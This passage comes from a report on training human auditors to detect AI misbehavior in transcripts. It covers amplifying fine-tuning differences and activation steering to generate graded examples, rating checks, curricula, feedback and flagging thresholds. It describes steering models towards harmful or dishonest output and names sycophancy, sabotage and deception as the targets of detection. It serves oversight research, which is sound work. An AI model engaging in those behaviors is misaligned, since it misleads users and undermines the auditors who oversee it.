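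There is a way to exaggerate a model organism further, and it closely resembles the caricature formula. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes extrapolating the difference between two versions of a model. At each step of writing, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). For versions M and N, the new probabilities are

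log p = log p(M) + α × [log p(M) − log p(N)] + a constant

When α is 0, the result is M, and larger values move the result further from N. The paper makes a rare failure more frequent by moving away from a version trained to suppress it. A trainer could use a model organism as M and the original model as N. But the formula amplifies everything that the fine-tuning changed, including style, and the same α can produce a large change in one model and a small one in another.

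### Adding a trait to a model's activations

The last method, activation steering, comes closest to a dial. A widely used version is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the process can start from nothing but a plain description of a trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, describe how it works:

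1. Write five pairs of instructions, one of each pair to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under each instruction, for a total of 200 answers.
3. Average the activations for each kind of instruction and subtract one average from the other. The result is the trait's direction, v.
4. While the model writes new answers, add a multiple of that direction to its activations, h:

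h′ = h + αv

A larger α gives more of the trait, and a negative one suppresses it.

If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered a model towards harmful behavior on 313 requests. With α at 1, every reply was coherent but only one met the paper's criterion for misalignment. With α at 3, only 20% of the replies were coherent, and with α at 5, only 1% were. The researchers added the direction at 16 of the model's layers, so steering fewer layers might allow a wider range of usable α values. Izawa and colleagues steered at a single layer, and coherence still collapsed, sooner when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge barely changed when this happened, so a trainer has to read the output. Izawa's team kept the text more coherent by steering only three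 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between words.

Steering also changes traits it isn't meant to change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built directions for 67 behaviors in three models, and 47 to 52 of them worked as intended in each model. Steering one behavior significantly changed between 22 and 33 others on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. The most common pattern was a shift between elaborate and terse answers. Cutting every reply to the same length wouldn't prevent most of these side effects, because length explained at most 19% of them.

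These results seem to conflict with the 2025 experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, which cleanly separated praise from agreement. The most likely reason is that those experiments tracked only three behaviors, while Ong and colleagues tracked 67. Steering can leave praise unchanged and still make replies longer or more confident.

A steering direction also may not do what its name suggests. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their model organisms towards honesty, the models often confessed to misbehavior they didn't have. Someone who steered a model towards dishonesty to produce examples of deception would have to check that each statement contradicted what the model had reason to believe.

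Ong and colleagues' procedure adapts well to graded examples. They found the widest range of α that kept the text intact and chose five evenly spaced values within it. They then generated four replies at each value and had another model rate them. A trainer could pick the replies that form the smoothest series and edit out unwanted differences between them.

Steering is a lot of work for misbehavior that someone could write by hand. It is more attractive for features that are hard to name, such as a bias throughout a model's reasoning, because finding a steering direction requires only two sets of examples that differ in the feature.

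### Checks before anyone trains on the examples

People who don't know the intended strengths should rate each series, whatever method produced it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* has eight items they could use. Three measure uncritical agreement, for example whether the chatbot questioned the user's assumptions, three measure obsequiousness, and two measure excitement. On a five-point scale, readers gave chatbots instructed to be sycophantic an average of 4.09 and the others 2.70, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings follow normal curves, a randomly chosen rating of a sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of a non-sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. With new readers and conversations, the difference fell to 1.57 standard deviations, which lowers that probability to about 87%.

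Those figures compare two extremes, and neighbouring strengths are harder to tell apart. If a difference of 2.32 were spread evenly over the four steps from the benign reply to strength 4, each step would be 0.58, and single ratings would put neighbours in the right order only about 66% of the time. So a trainer needs several raters per reply. Showing raters several versions together and asking them to pick the most and least sycophantic should also help. Vennemeyer and colleagues used this method to grade the intensity of praise.

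The scores for each part of the scale are as useful as the total. In the shop series, the score for uncritical agreement should rise from one version to the next while the scores for obsequiousness and excitement stay the same. If those two rise as well, the versions unintentionally differ in tone too.

AI raters are cheaper and separated the two kinds of chatbot even more sharply, by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations. But GPT-4 gave the sycophantic ones an average of 4.98 out of 5 for obsequiousness, which leaves almost no room for stronger examples to score higher. AI raters are therefore better suited to discarding failed examples than to ranking good ones.

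The scale can't show whether the agreement was deserved. One item, "supported A's viewpoint", is also true of a chatbot that supports a user who is right. Someone with the relevant knowledge has to judge that separately. Even informed people will disagree about some replies, and those replies are bad training material. In the 2026 study of praise, two teachers who each had more than 30 years of experience labelled replies as excessive or not. Their agreement with each other was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45.

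Transcripts need a separate rating for realism, and AI judges are a weak guide to it. The three judges that Slater and colleagues used agreed moderately well about behavior (0.63 to 0.75 on a similar scale) but hardly at all about realism (0.15 or less). The researchers attribute this to the realism scores being bunched together, with most averages between 7.4 and 8.7 out of 10. Even if they are right, scores that close can't show which of two transcripts is more realistic. A better check is to mix the made-up transcripts with real ones and ask experienced auditors which are which.

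Exaggerated examples will seem less realistic than subtle ones, but this matters less than making the benign counterparts look equally artificial. If the misbehaving transcripts are synthetic and the benign ones come from real users, auditors can score well by flagging whatever looks fake, a skill that will be useless in real audits.

The last check is for features other than the misbehavior that give the answer away. A trainer can record properties of each transcript, such as length, number of exclamation marks, and warmth as rated by someone who doesn't know the labels. A program then finds the rule based on these properties that best picks out the misbehaving transcript in half of the matched pairs, and tests it on the other half. With 100 pairs in the second half, anything from about 40 to 60 correct answers is compatible with guessing.

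People should take this test too, because they may notice things nobody thought to record. The trainer can blank out the passage that reveals the misbehavior, along with the corresponding passage in the benign counterpart, and ask readers to guess which transcript contains the misbehavior. Readers would have no clues in the shop series, where the rest of the reply is identical, but they may well find some in transcripts that a model wrote from start to finish. If the sycophantic reply is longer in 70 of 100 pairs, for example, the trainer can lengthen some of the honest replies and run the test again.

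## Ordering the examples and giving feedback

Once the examples pass these checks, the trainer has to decide where to start, how fast to reduce the exaggeration, whether to show each misbehaving transcript beside its benign counterpart, what feedback to give, and when to end the training. Experiments offer some guidance on each choice, though almost all of them used pictures or sounds rather than transcripts.

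### Finding out which examples are easy

A trainer who wants to start with easy examples can't identify them from strength ratings alone, as the shop series illustrated.

Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, faced this problem with photographs of skin lesions, some of them melanomas and others harmless. Their Ease method predicts how hard each image will be without training anyone first:

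1. People with no medical training see nine images in a grid and pick the two that look most like the one in the centre. For a set of 237 images, 112 people judged 3,024 grids.
2. A program places the images in a three-dimensional space so that images people judged similar lie close together.
3. The program gives more weight to the dimensions that best separate the two categories, then calculates each image's score:

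Ease = similarity to images in the same category / similarity to all other images

Suppose a melanoma's similarities to other melanomas add up to 6 and its similarities to harmless lesions add up to 2. Its Ease is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75. If the totals were reversed, its Ease would be 0.25, because it would look more like a harmless lesion.

Ease scores hardly predicted which images students got right before training (a correlation of 0.15) but predicted it well afterwards (0.66). So the method finds the cases that stay hard for people who have learned the categories.

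The method would be very slow for transcripts. At three minutes a transcript, each judgment would require 27 minutes to read nine transcripts, and 3,024 judgments would take about 1,360 hours. A trainer who has run the baseline test already has a quicker measure of difficulty, the share of untrained auditors who missed the misbehavior in each transcript. With 12 auditors, that share is precise enough to separate clearly easy transcripts from clearly hard ones, but not to rank transcripts of similar difficulty.

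### Easy first or hard first

Roads and colleagues used the scores to divide 96 training images into easy, medium and hard thirds. They gave 62 students 384 practice trials each, with feedback after every answer. Half worked from easy to hard and half from hard to easy, and everyone saw the same images equally often. Both groups improved substantially on a test with 48 images not used in training, with no reliable difference between the groups.

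The paper's title therefore overstates the test result. The easy-first group did score 1.15 standard deviations higher in the middle of training, when both groups were practising on the same medium images. When 52 of the students retook the test two weeks later, everyone's scores had dropped, but the easy-first students had lost less on easy and medium images (by 0.62 and 0.77 standard deviations). They had lost slightly more on hard images, though that difference could be due to chance. Hard images correspond to the subtle cases an auditor sees, so the better retention was on the kinds of cases where auditors need it least.

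The study can't show that the two orders are equally good either. Roads and colleagues chose the number of students to detect a large difference, 0.8 standard deviations. With 31 students in each group, they had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.5.

Spiering and Ashby (2008), in *Initial training with difficult items facilitates information integration*, compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders of training items. All three worked equally well when people could reason their way to an explicit rule, but when the rule was difficult to put into words, people who began with the hardest items did much better than the others.

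In the second task, people sorted striped patterns, and they had to combine the width of the stripes with their tilt to sort them correctly. A rule based on only one feature would sort all of the easiest patterns correctly, but only 80% of the moderate ones and 60% of the hardest. Spiering and Ashby argued that easy examples let people keep using such a rule, while people given hard examples quickly learn that it fails.

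Auditors can make some judgments with a rule that is easy to state, such as checking whether a reply leaves a false claim uncorrected. Praise is harder to reduce to a rule because the auditor has to weigh it against what the user deserves. An auditor who starts with gushing examples could learn just to count compliments, which would stop working once the examples became subtle.

However, the evidence for starting with hard examples has not held up. *Initial training with difficult items does not facilitate category learning* (Edmunds, Wills and Milton, 2017) reports four experiments with 176 students, including a full repeat of the original study. In every experiment, students who began with hard items did no better than those who began with easy ones in the next block that both groups shared. The easy-first students scored 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points higher, but these differences could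 all be due to chance.

In the last block of the full repeat, the hard-first students were about 5 points ahead, which was also inconclusive. They had just practised on easy items, so either that practice or their hard start could explain the lead. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that the original result was probably a false positive. They suspect that the original study's feedback may have contributed, because a low tone meant "correct" and a high one "incorrect", and a few of their own students learned the categories but pressed the wrong keys. Most of their students could also describe an explicit rule, often a complicated one, for categories that were supposed to be hard to put into words.

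Spiering and Ashby's worry about simple rules is still reasonable, and a newer experiment suggests a better way to address it. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. One feature gave the right answer for six of the bugs, but people had to combine features to identify the two exceptions. Each person saw every bug equally often over five blocks of 48 trials, in one of three orders.

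| Share of exceptions during training | People using the rule and its exceptions at test |
|---|---|
| Rose from none to half | 65% |
| Stayed at a quarter | 44% |
| Fell from half to none | 19% |

Recent practice probably explains part of this gap, since the most successful group had just seen many exceptions and the least successful group had just seen none. Either way, the result supports teaching the basic rule first and the exceptions last.

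For auditors, the exceptions are near-misses, benign transcripts that a simple rule would flag. One example is a reply that agrees completely with a user who is right. Another is an agent that can't test a backup but tells the company and waits. Near-misses should be rare at first and common by the end.

### How fast to reduce the exaggeration

By this stage auditors have read a briefing that names the feature to look for, and Pashler and Mozer found no benefit from fading once learners knew the feature. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* (Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues, 2017) suggests that fading can still help a little. In two experiments, people judged whether a series of rising tones was fast or slow. The instructions, the answer keys and the on-screen question all made clear that speed was what mattered.

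Each listener practised with both low-pitched and high-pitched tones. In one pitch range, the difference in speed began large and shrank, while in the other it stayed small throughout. On a test without feedback, 20 listeners did about half a standard deviation better in the range where the difference had shrunk. Another 18 listeners showed the same advantage a day later on a new task that included shorter sounds. Knowing to listen for speed can't explain this, because speed mattered equally in both ranges.

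These are small experiments on simple sounds, and Wisniewski and colleagues caution that even a similar study with images might turn out differently. But the benefit stayed largely within the range covered by the fading, so a trainer shouldn't expect fading with sycophancy to help auditors spot sabotage, and each misbehavior probably needs its own series of examples.

The second experiment also provides a model for how quickly to increase the difficulty. The gap in speed was 3.6 units in the first of six blocks, 2.5 in the second, 1.6 in the third and 0.5 in the last three, so the listeners spent half of their practice at the smallest difference.

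Another option is to adjust the difficulty to each learner's answers. Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, made a task harder after two correct answers in a row and easier after any mistake. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the difficulty settles where p² = ½, so the learner is right about 71% of the time. This rule suits images that people can judge in seconds. With transcripts that take three minutes each, the difficulty would change on very little evidence, and a learner who was guessing would get two in a row right a quarter of the time.

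It is safer to use batches of transcripts to decide when an auditor moves to a lower strength. If moving requires judging at least 10 of 12 transcripts correctly, someone guessing would pass only about 2% of the time, while someone who is right 90% of the time would pass on 89% of attempts.

### Showing the benign counterpart alongside

Hughes and Thomas (2021) conclude in their review, *Visual category learning*, that no single way of presenting examples is always best. When two categories look alike, the methods that work best emphasise the differences between them. Subtle sycophancy looks a lot like ordinary helpfulness, which is a reason to show them in matched pairs.

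In *Comparison Training Improves Perceptual Learning of Skin Cancer Diagnoses*, Jacoby, Massey and Kellman (2024) gave beginners 40 minutes to learn ten kinds of skin lesion. One group saw the name of a lesion and chose which of two images showed it. The other groups named the lesion in a single image or in each of two images side by side. The group that chose between images did better by a medium-sized margin on single-image tests, both immediately and a week later. Naming the lesions in two images at once was no better than naming one. A trainer who shows a pair of replies should therefore ask "Which of these is sycophantic?" rather than just display them.

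In a follow-up, Jacoby, Massey and Kellman (2025), in *Perceptual Learning in Dermatology*, showed learners a comparison of two kinds of lesion when they kept confusing them. These learners reached the required standard faster than people who saw only single images, and did better on every measure than people who got comparisons of randomly chosen lesions. An auditor who keeps flagging near-misses could likewise see one beside a genuine case.

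The results of Marris and colleagues suggest the opposite. People with no medical training learned to grade fat in the liver from 1 to 7 using ultrasound images. After four sessions of grading one liver at a time, 90 people had reduced their average error by 0.69 grades. Another 71 people, who practised by choosing between two livers, reduced theirs by only 0.33. The comparison is imperfect because the second group saw half as many images of each liver and came from a separate experiment. But the second group had also never practised grading, which the test required.

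Auditors would face a similar problem if they practised only on pairs. They would already know that one of the two transcripts is bad, so they wouldn't learn where to set their criterion. They also won't have a benign counterpart for comparison in a real audit. Training should introduce each new strength with pairs, then move to single transcripts.

### What feedback to give

The closest evidence for transcripts comes from Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by an AI model, and asked which was which and how confident they were. Some participants learned after each pair whether they were right, and the others got only their overall results, at the end.

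Immediate feedback made people more accurate, even though nobody told them what to look for, and brought their confidence closer to how often they were right. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Auditors should therefore rate their confidence before seeing each correct answer.

Feedback should come immediately after each transcript. In one experiment in Hughes and Thomas's review, lengthening the delay from half a second to five seconds lowered later accuracy from 68% to 56% for categories that were hard to put into words. The longer delay made no difference when people could state the rule. In other experiments in the review, the drop in accuracy disappeared when researchers changed what people saw while they waited, so a short delay may not matter much.

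Explanations are less certain to help. In a further experiment with 200 people, Marris and colleagues added notes and arrows pointing out the relevant features of each liver, and also tried introducing the features one at a time. Neither improved learning, perhaps because the features varied by degree and were useful only in combination. A missing correction in a transcript is easier to point to than these features. It makes sense to have auditors mark the passage they think shows the misbehavior before they get feedback, then show them the right one. Their marks also show when someone has flagged the right transcript for the wrong reason.

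Feedback then has to become less frequent, because accuracy can fall once feedback stops, as it did with color saturation. None of these experiments withdrew feedback gradually, so there is no tested schedule to copy.

### When to stop

More practice eventually stops helping. In the liver study, people's average error over the last 20 trials of each session fell from 1.36 grades in the first session to 1.16, 1.11 and 1.07 in the next three. The improvements after the second session were too small to distinguish from chance, and people were still much less accurate than the experts at the end. The experts also drew on knowledge of livers and ultrasound that the 400 practice trials didn't teach. An auditor whose progress has stalled may likewise need a lesson in code or statistics more than additional transcripts.

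One auditor's scores are too noisy to show a plateau. For someone who is right 70% of the time, the standard error on a batch of 12 is about 13 percentage points. Averaging over 20 auditors reduces it to about 3 points, so the trainer should use a pilot group to decide how long the course will be.

### A worked training plan

This plan covers one misbehavior, quiet agreement, and uses series like the shop example. It assumes that auditors have read the briefing, that they take three minutes to read a transcript, and that they often missed examples at strengths 1 and 2 in the baseline test. The plan treats those two strengths as real strength.

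| Session | Strength | Matched pairs | Single transcripts | Near-misses among the benign singles | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 misbehaving, 6 benign | 0 | After every answer |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 misbehaving, 6 benign | 2 | After every answer |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 misbehaving, 6 benign | 3 | After every pair and every second single |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 6 misbehaving, 18 benign | 9 | Only at the end |
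| Refresher, two weeks later | 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 misbehaving, 9 benign | 4 | After every answer |

In sessions 1 and 2, an auditor who judges fewer than 10 of the 12 single transcripts correctly gets another 12 before moving on. Session 3 has no such rule, because some cases at real strength may be too faint for any auditor to score that high.

| Choice | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated examples first | Gave Roads and colleagues' students an advantage during training, but not on the main test | Weak evidence |
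| Half of the four sessions at real strength | Matches the pace in Wisniewski and colleagues' second experiment | Evidence from sounds |
| More near-misses over time | Helped people learn exceptions in the experiment by Rubruck and colleagues | Evidence for the direction, judgment for the numbers |
| Pairs, then singles | Pairs highlight the difference, and singles match the job | Mixed evidence, judgment for the ratio |
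| Half benign in sessions 1 to 3 | Each pair needs one benign transcript, and flagging everything scores only 50% | Judgment |
| Three-quarters benign in session 4 | Misbehavior is rarer at work, and its frequency in training can affect how readily people flag | Judgment for the exact share |
| Immediate feedback in sessions 1 and 2 | Improved accuracy and confidence in Milička and colleagues' study | Evidence from short texts |
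| Less feedback in sessions 3 and 4 | Prepares auditors to work without it | Judgment |
| Four sessions of 24 transcripts | Marris and colleagues saw little gain after two sessions, but auditors also need practice without feedback. Each session takes 72 minutes of reading | Judgment |
| Refresher after two weeks | The students' scores on skin lesions had dropped by then | Evidence for the need, judgment for the timing and size |

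The whole plan uses 108 transcripts, which take about five and a half hours to read, plus time for feedback. It needs 90 topics, because no auditor should see the same topic twice except within a pair. Writing a misbehaving and a benign version of each topic would take 60 hours at 20 minutes a version. Having both versions would let the trainer swap them between auditors, so that no topic always involves misbehavior.

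The starting strength should depend on the pilot's results. If almost everyone in the pilot passes session 1 on the first attempt, the next group can start at strength 3 and spend the time saved on subtle cases.

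## Preventing false alarms and missed subtle cases

An auditor who passes this course has shown that they can identify misbehavior in one set of transcripts, but not how readily they will flag transcripts at work. Practice on exaggerated examples may lead some auditors to expect misbehavior to be blatant and miss subtle cases, and others to expect it everywhere and flag transcripts that have nothing wrong with them.

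### Equal skill, different lines

Suppose an auditor rates how suspicious each transcript seems on a numerical scale. Benign transcripts average 0, subtle cases average 1 and exaggerated examples average 4. The ratings in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The auditor flags every transcript rated above some threshold.

If auditors practice only on benign and exaggerated transcripts, in equal numbers, the best place to draw the line is 2, halfway between the two groups. That line gives the right answer 98% of the time, so feedback will give auditors little reason to move it. At work, the same line catches only 16% of subtle cases and flags 2% of benign transcripts. An auditor who leaves the course suspicious of everything might draw the line at 0.5 instead, which catches 69% of subtle cases but flags 31% of benign transcripts.

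| Line | Exaggerated examples caught | Subtle cases caught | Benign transcripts flagged | d′ for subtle cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 16% | 2% | 1 |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | 69% | 31% | 1 |

Sensitivity to subtle cases is the same in both rows, since only the line has moved. A final exam with only benign and exaggerated transcripts would hide how moving the line affects subtle cases. The auditor with the line at 2 would score 98% and the other 85%, but the first would miss five out of six subtle cases. Peak shift, which makes people respond most strongly to cases more extreme than the ones they studied, could make subtle cases look even less like misbehavior.

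Neither line is wrong in itself. The better choice depends on how common misbehavior is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 2% of transcripts contain subtle misbehavior, and one miss does as much harm as r false alarms, the line that minimises the total harm is

line = ½ + ln(49 / r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and 49 is the number of benign transcripts for every misbehaving one. The line at 0.5 is best when r is 49, and the line at 2 is best when r is about 11. When r is 20, the best line is about 1.4, which catches 35% of subtle cases and flags 8% of benign transcripts. An organisation therefore has to decide roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm before a trainer can call an auditor too strict or too lax. If no line is good enough, the auditors need more skill or better tools.

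### What a flag is worth

False alarms can outnumber genuine catches even when the false-alarm rate is low. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain misbehavior, an auditor who catches 15 of them and flags 5% of the 980 benign transcripts raises 49 false alarms, for 64 flags in total. An auditor who also catches 15 but flags 17% of the benign transcripts raises about 167 false alarms, for about 180 flags in total.

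The more selective auditor is right on 23% of flags, and the other on about 8%. If each flag takes half an hour to check, confirming the same 15 cases takes 32 hours with the more selective auditor's flags and about 90 with the other's. A colleague who has to check a dozen flags to find one real case may also start to skim them and could miss some of the real cases.

### How lie-detection training raised suspicion

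Police training shows how a course can increase suspicion without increasing skill. In a 1999 experiment, Kassin and Fong randomly assigned some students to learn the Reid technique, a widely used police interviewing method that teaches investigators to treat behaviors such as slouching and looking away as signs of lying. The students then watched suspects, only some of whom were guilty, deny committing a mock crime. According to *On the Psychology of Confessions* (Kassin, 2005), the trained students were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident and gave more reasons for their judgments. The training also made them more inclined to see guilt.

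Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's Guilty!*, tested whether real investigators would do better. They showed recorded denials to 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario and compared their judgments with those of 20 trained and 20 untrained students. Each person saw eight suspects, half of them guilty. Participants with more training and experience were more likely to call a suspect deceitful, but the investigators were no better than the students at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones, despite being more confident. A reanalysis of six earlier studies gave the same result, although only two had tested training.

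Part of the trouble was probably what the courses taught. Slouching and looking away are poor signs of lying, so a person who learns to notice them becomes more suspicious without gaining better evidence. Training in more sophisticated cues has also had disappointing results. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to learn to recognise fleeting facial expressions, to take a bogus course or to receive no training, and the first group did no better than the others. An auditor whose practice examples overemphasise praise or exclamation marks would have the same problem.

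The broader evidence is more encouraging. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 controlled studies and found that training improved accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the eleven studies that reported lies and truths separately, training improved recognition of lies by 0.42 standard deviations and hardly changed recognition of truths (0.06). If training had only made people more suspicious, they would have recognised fewer truths. So the average course seems to teach some skill, and the result Meissner and Kassin found can happen but doesn't always. But the effect varied between studies, and recognition of truths fell significantly in three of the eleven and rose significantly in six.

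Accuracy gains depended heavily on what a course taught. Training people to assess the content of an account, such as its detail and logical structure, improved accuracy by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for courses on body language and voice and 0.19 for feedback alone. This is good news for auditors, who mostly have only words to judge.

Training people to recognise signs of truth improved their recognition of truths by 0.78 standard deviations, while training them to recognise signs of lying barely changed it (−0.05). All the courses about signs of truth also taught verbal content, so either feature could explain the gain. Still, it would be sensible to teach auditors to recognise good behavior, such as an agent reporting its own failed test, as well as suspicious behavior.

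### Games that make people doubt the news

Researchers who study misinformation have argued over a similar problem. Bad News and Go Viral! are browser games that expose players to common techniques for producing misinformation, in the hope that they will resist it later. This is called inoculation, by analogy with vaccines made from a weakened virus. Players usually gave fake news lower ratings after a game, so the games seemed to work.

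*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these studies. It treated every point on the rating scale as a possible cutoff between "true" and "false" and plotted the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each one, which gives a curve. A player who becomes warier moves along the same curve, while a player who gets better at telling true news from fake moves to a higher one. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games did not raise the curve but made players more likely to call any news false.

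The reanalysis does not show why this happens. Players may demand more evidence before they believe something, or all news may look less true to them than before. In the second case, players could feel that their standards had not changed. The same could happen to auditors, who might then deny that the course had made them warier.

Four research teams later repeated one of the original experiments with a larger number of true tweets. Playing Bad News reduced belief in the true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in the false ones.

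Researchers disagree about whether psychological inoculation against misinformation improves discrimination, the ability to tell true from false, or only makes people more wary. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, which pooled 42 studies, reports that inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20, whereas wariness alone would have lowered both. But people who start using the ends of the rating scale more could produce the same pattern in average ratings without telling true from false any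 better. A rival analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants found that inoculation made people stricter without improving discrimination.

The dispute over the games is not settled, but either way, the early studies show that a researcher who looks mainly at the fakes can easily mistake wariness for skill.

### When misbehavior becomes rare

Auditors will also see much less misbehavior at work than in training, where half of the transcripts may contain it. This difference could change their threshold for flagging a transcript, even if the course had set it well.

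In many experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2007 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives. When the proportion of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, people missed considerably more of the weapons, mainly because they became less willing to call an ambiguous shape a weapon. Radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, so professional experience doesn't remove it.

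People also tend to stop searching sooner when they aren't finding targets, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*. The paper puts the prevalence of cancer in breast screening at around 0.5% of images. Stopping early is a different problem from being too reluctant to flag behavior, because an auditor who stops halfway through a long coding session can't catch sabotage at the end, however suspicious they are.

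*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) found that people broadened a category when examples of it became rare. Participants saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and judged whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the range gradually fell from 50% to 6%. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening.

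In the experiment closest to auditing, participants approved or rejected 240 written proposals for scientific studies, as an ethics board would. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Auditors who seldom see serious misbehavior might likewise start to flag slightly generous compliments as misbehavior.

The effect persisted when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, when they asked people to be consistent, and when they also offered $10 bonuses to the five most consistent participants, though the bonus seemed to make the shift smaller. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer ambiguous dots blue. A course full of misbehavior could therefore lead auditors to count fewer ambiguous cases as misbehavior, and returning to work, where misbehavior is rarer, could lead them to count more again.

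Lyu, Levari and colleagues worked out why the two lines of research disagreed. Many of the search experiments gave people feedback, while the ethics, face and dot experiments didn't. So they had 51 people judge dots both with and without feedback, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% partway through each condition. After the cut, people became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and laxer when they didn't. Sensitivity barely changed in either condition.

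They attribute this to people keeping track of whatever they can see. Without feedback, someone may notice that they mostly say "no" and start saying "yes" more often. With feedback, they notice that most of their errors are now false alarms and start saying "yes" less often.

The widening is also the less dependable of the two effects. In Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, 25 novices and 21 medical professionals looked for abnormal blood cells as the share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20%. Both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal when they received feedback, the professionals less so, and neither group changed reliably without it. The paper also reviews three face-matching experiments without feedback. The widening was clear in one, small in another and absent in the third.

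Auditors at work get feedback on some mistakes but not others. They may learn that a flag was a false alarm when a colleague follows it up, but usually nobody finds out when they miss a subtle case. If Lyu and colleagues are right about how people respond to their errors, this one-sided feedback should make auditors steadily stricter, while auditors who never hear whether their flags were right are more likely to become laxer.

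### Measuring overconfidence

An auditor who draws the line between acceptable behavior and misbehavior in the wrong place is harder to correct when they are sure of it. In Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005), *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, 61 students and 57 investigators judged ten confessions by prison inmates, half of them made up for the study. The students were right 58.8% of the time and the investigators 48.3%, about as often as guessing would be. Yet the investigators were more confident, averaging 7.35 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 6.21 for the students. Across all participants, more confident people were slightly less accurate (a correlation of −0.23).

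The investigators mostly erred by believing false confessions. To test whether they had simply expected most confessions to be true, Kassin and colleagues told a new group that exactly half were. Among investigators who watched the confessions on video, the share of false confessions they believed fell from 73.6% to 53.0%. But they were still right only 48.5% of the time, and their average confidence was still 7.03. Telling investigators the prevalence made them less inclined to believe confessions, but did not make them more accurate or much less confident. The new group included only 20 investigators, so the exact figures are uncertain.

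A ten-point scale can show that one group is more confident than another, but not how overconfident either is, because a 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Auditors should instead state the chance that their judgment is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The trainer then groups the judgments by stated confidence and checks how many in each group were right. Suppose an auditor's results on 100 practice transcripts look like this:

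| Stated confidence | Judgments | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% |

The auditor's average confidence is 78.5%, but they are right 70% of the time, so they are overconfident by 8.5 percentage points. Their confidence matches their accuracy when they are guessing, so the overconfidence comes entirely from the judgments they feel surer about. With 100 judgments, the accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so some of the gap could be luck. Results from a whole group of auditors would be more reliable.

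Calibration can be misleading when misbehavior is rare. An auditor who passes every transcript with 98% confidence would be perfectly calibrated if 2% of transcripts contained misbehavior, but would catch none of it. The trainer should therefore check flags and passes separately.

Flags need particular care because their accuracy depends on prevalence. If p is the share of transcripts with misbehavior, the share of flags that are right is

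p × hit rate / [p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate]

The selective auditor from the earlier example has a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 5%. When half of the practice transcripts contain misbehavior, 94% of this auditor's flags are correct, but when only 2% of transcripts contain it, 23% are. An auditor who learned in training to be 94% sure of a flag will be badly overconfident at work, even though their skill and their line haven't changed.

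### Benign counterparts and near-misses

Including benign counterparts in the training is the most direct way to keep auditors from suspecting everything, because feedback then shows them each false alarm. Hauch and colleagues' results on signs of truth support this indirectly. So does the dispute over the misinformation games, because players who study only the tricks of misinformation get little practice in recognising reliable news. However, no experiment in either field tested matched transcripts.

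The benign counterparts have to include near-misses, which look suspicious but are harmless. If every benign example were plainly innocent, an auditor with a very low threshold for flagging misbehavior could still do well on them. With near-misses, an overly suspicious auditor can make mistakes.

Benign counterparts do less to prevent missed subtle cases. In the opening example, an auditor could study any number of benign and exaggerated transcripts and still set the line at 2, because only practice on subtle cases gives them a reason to lower it.

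### Practice at realistic prevalence

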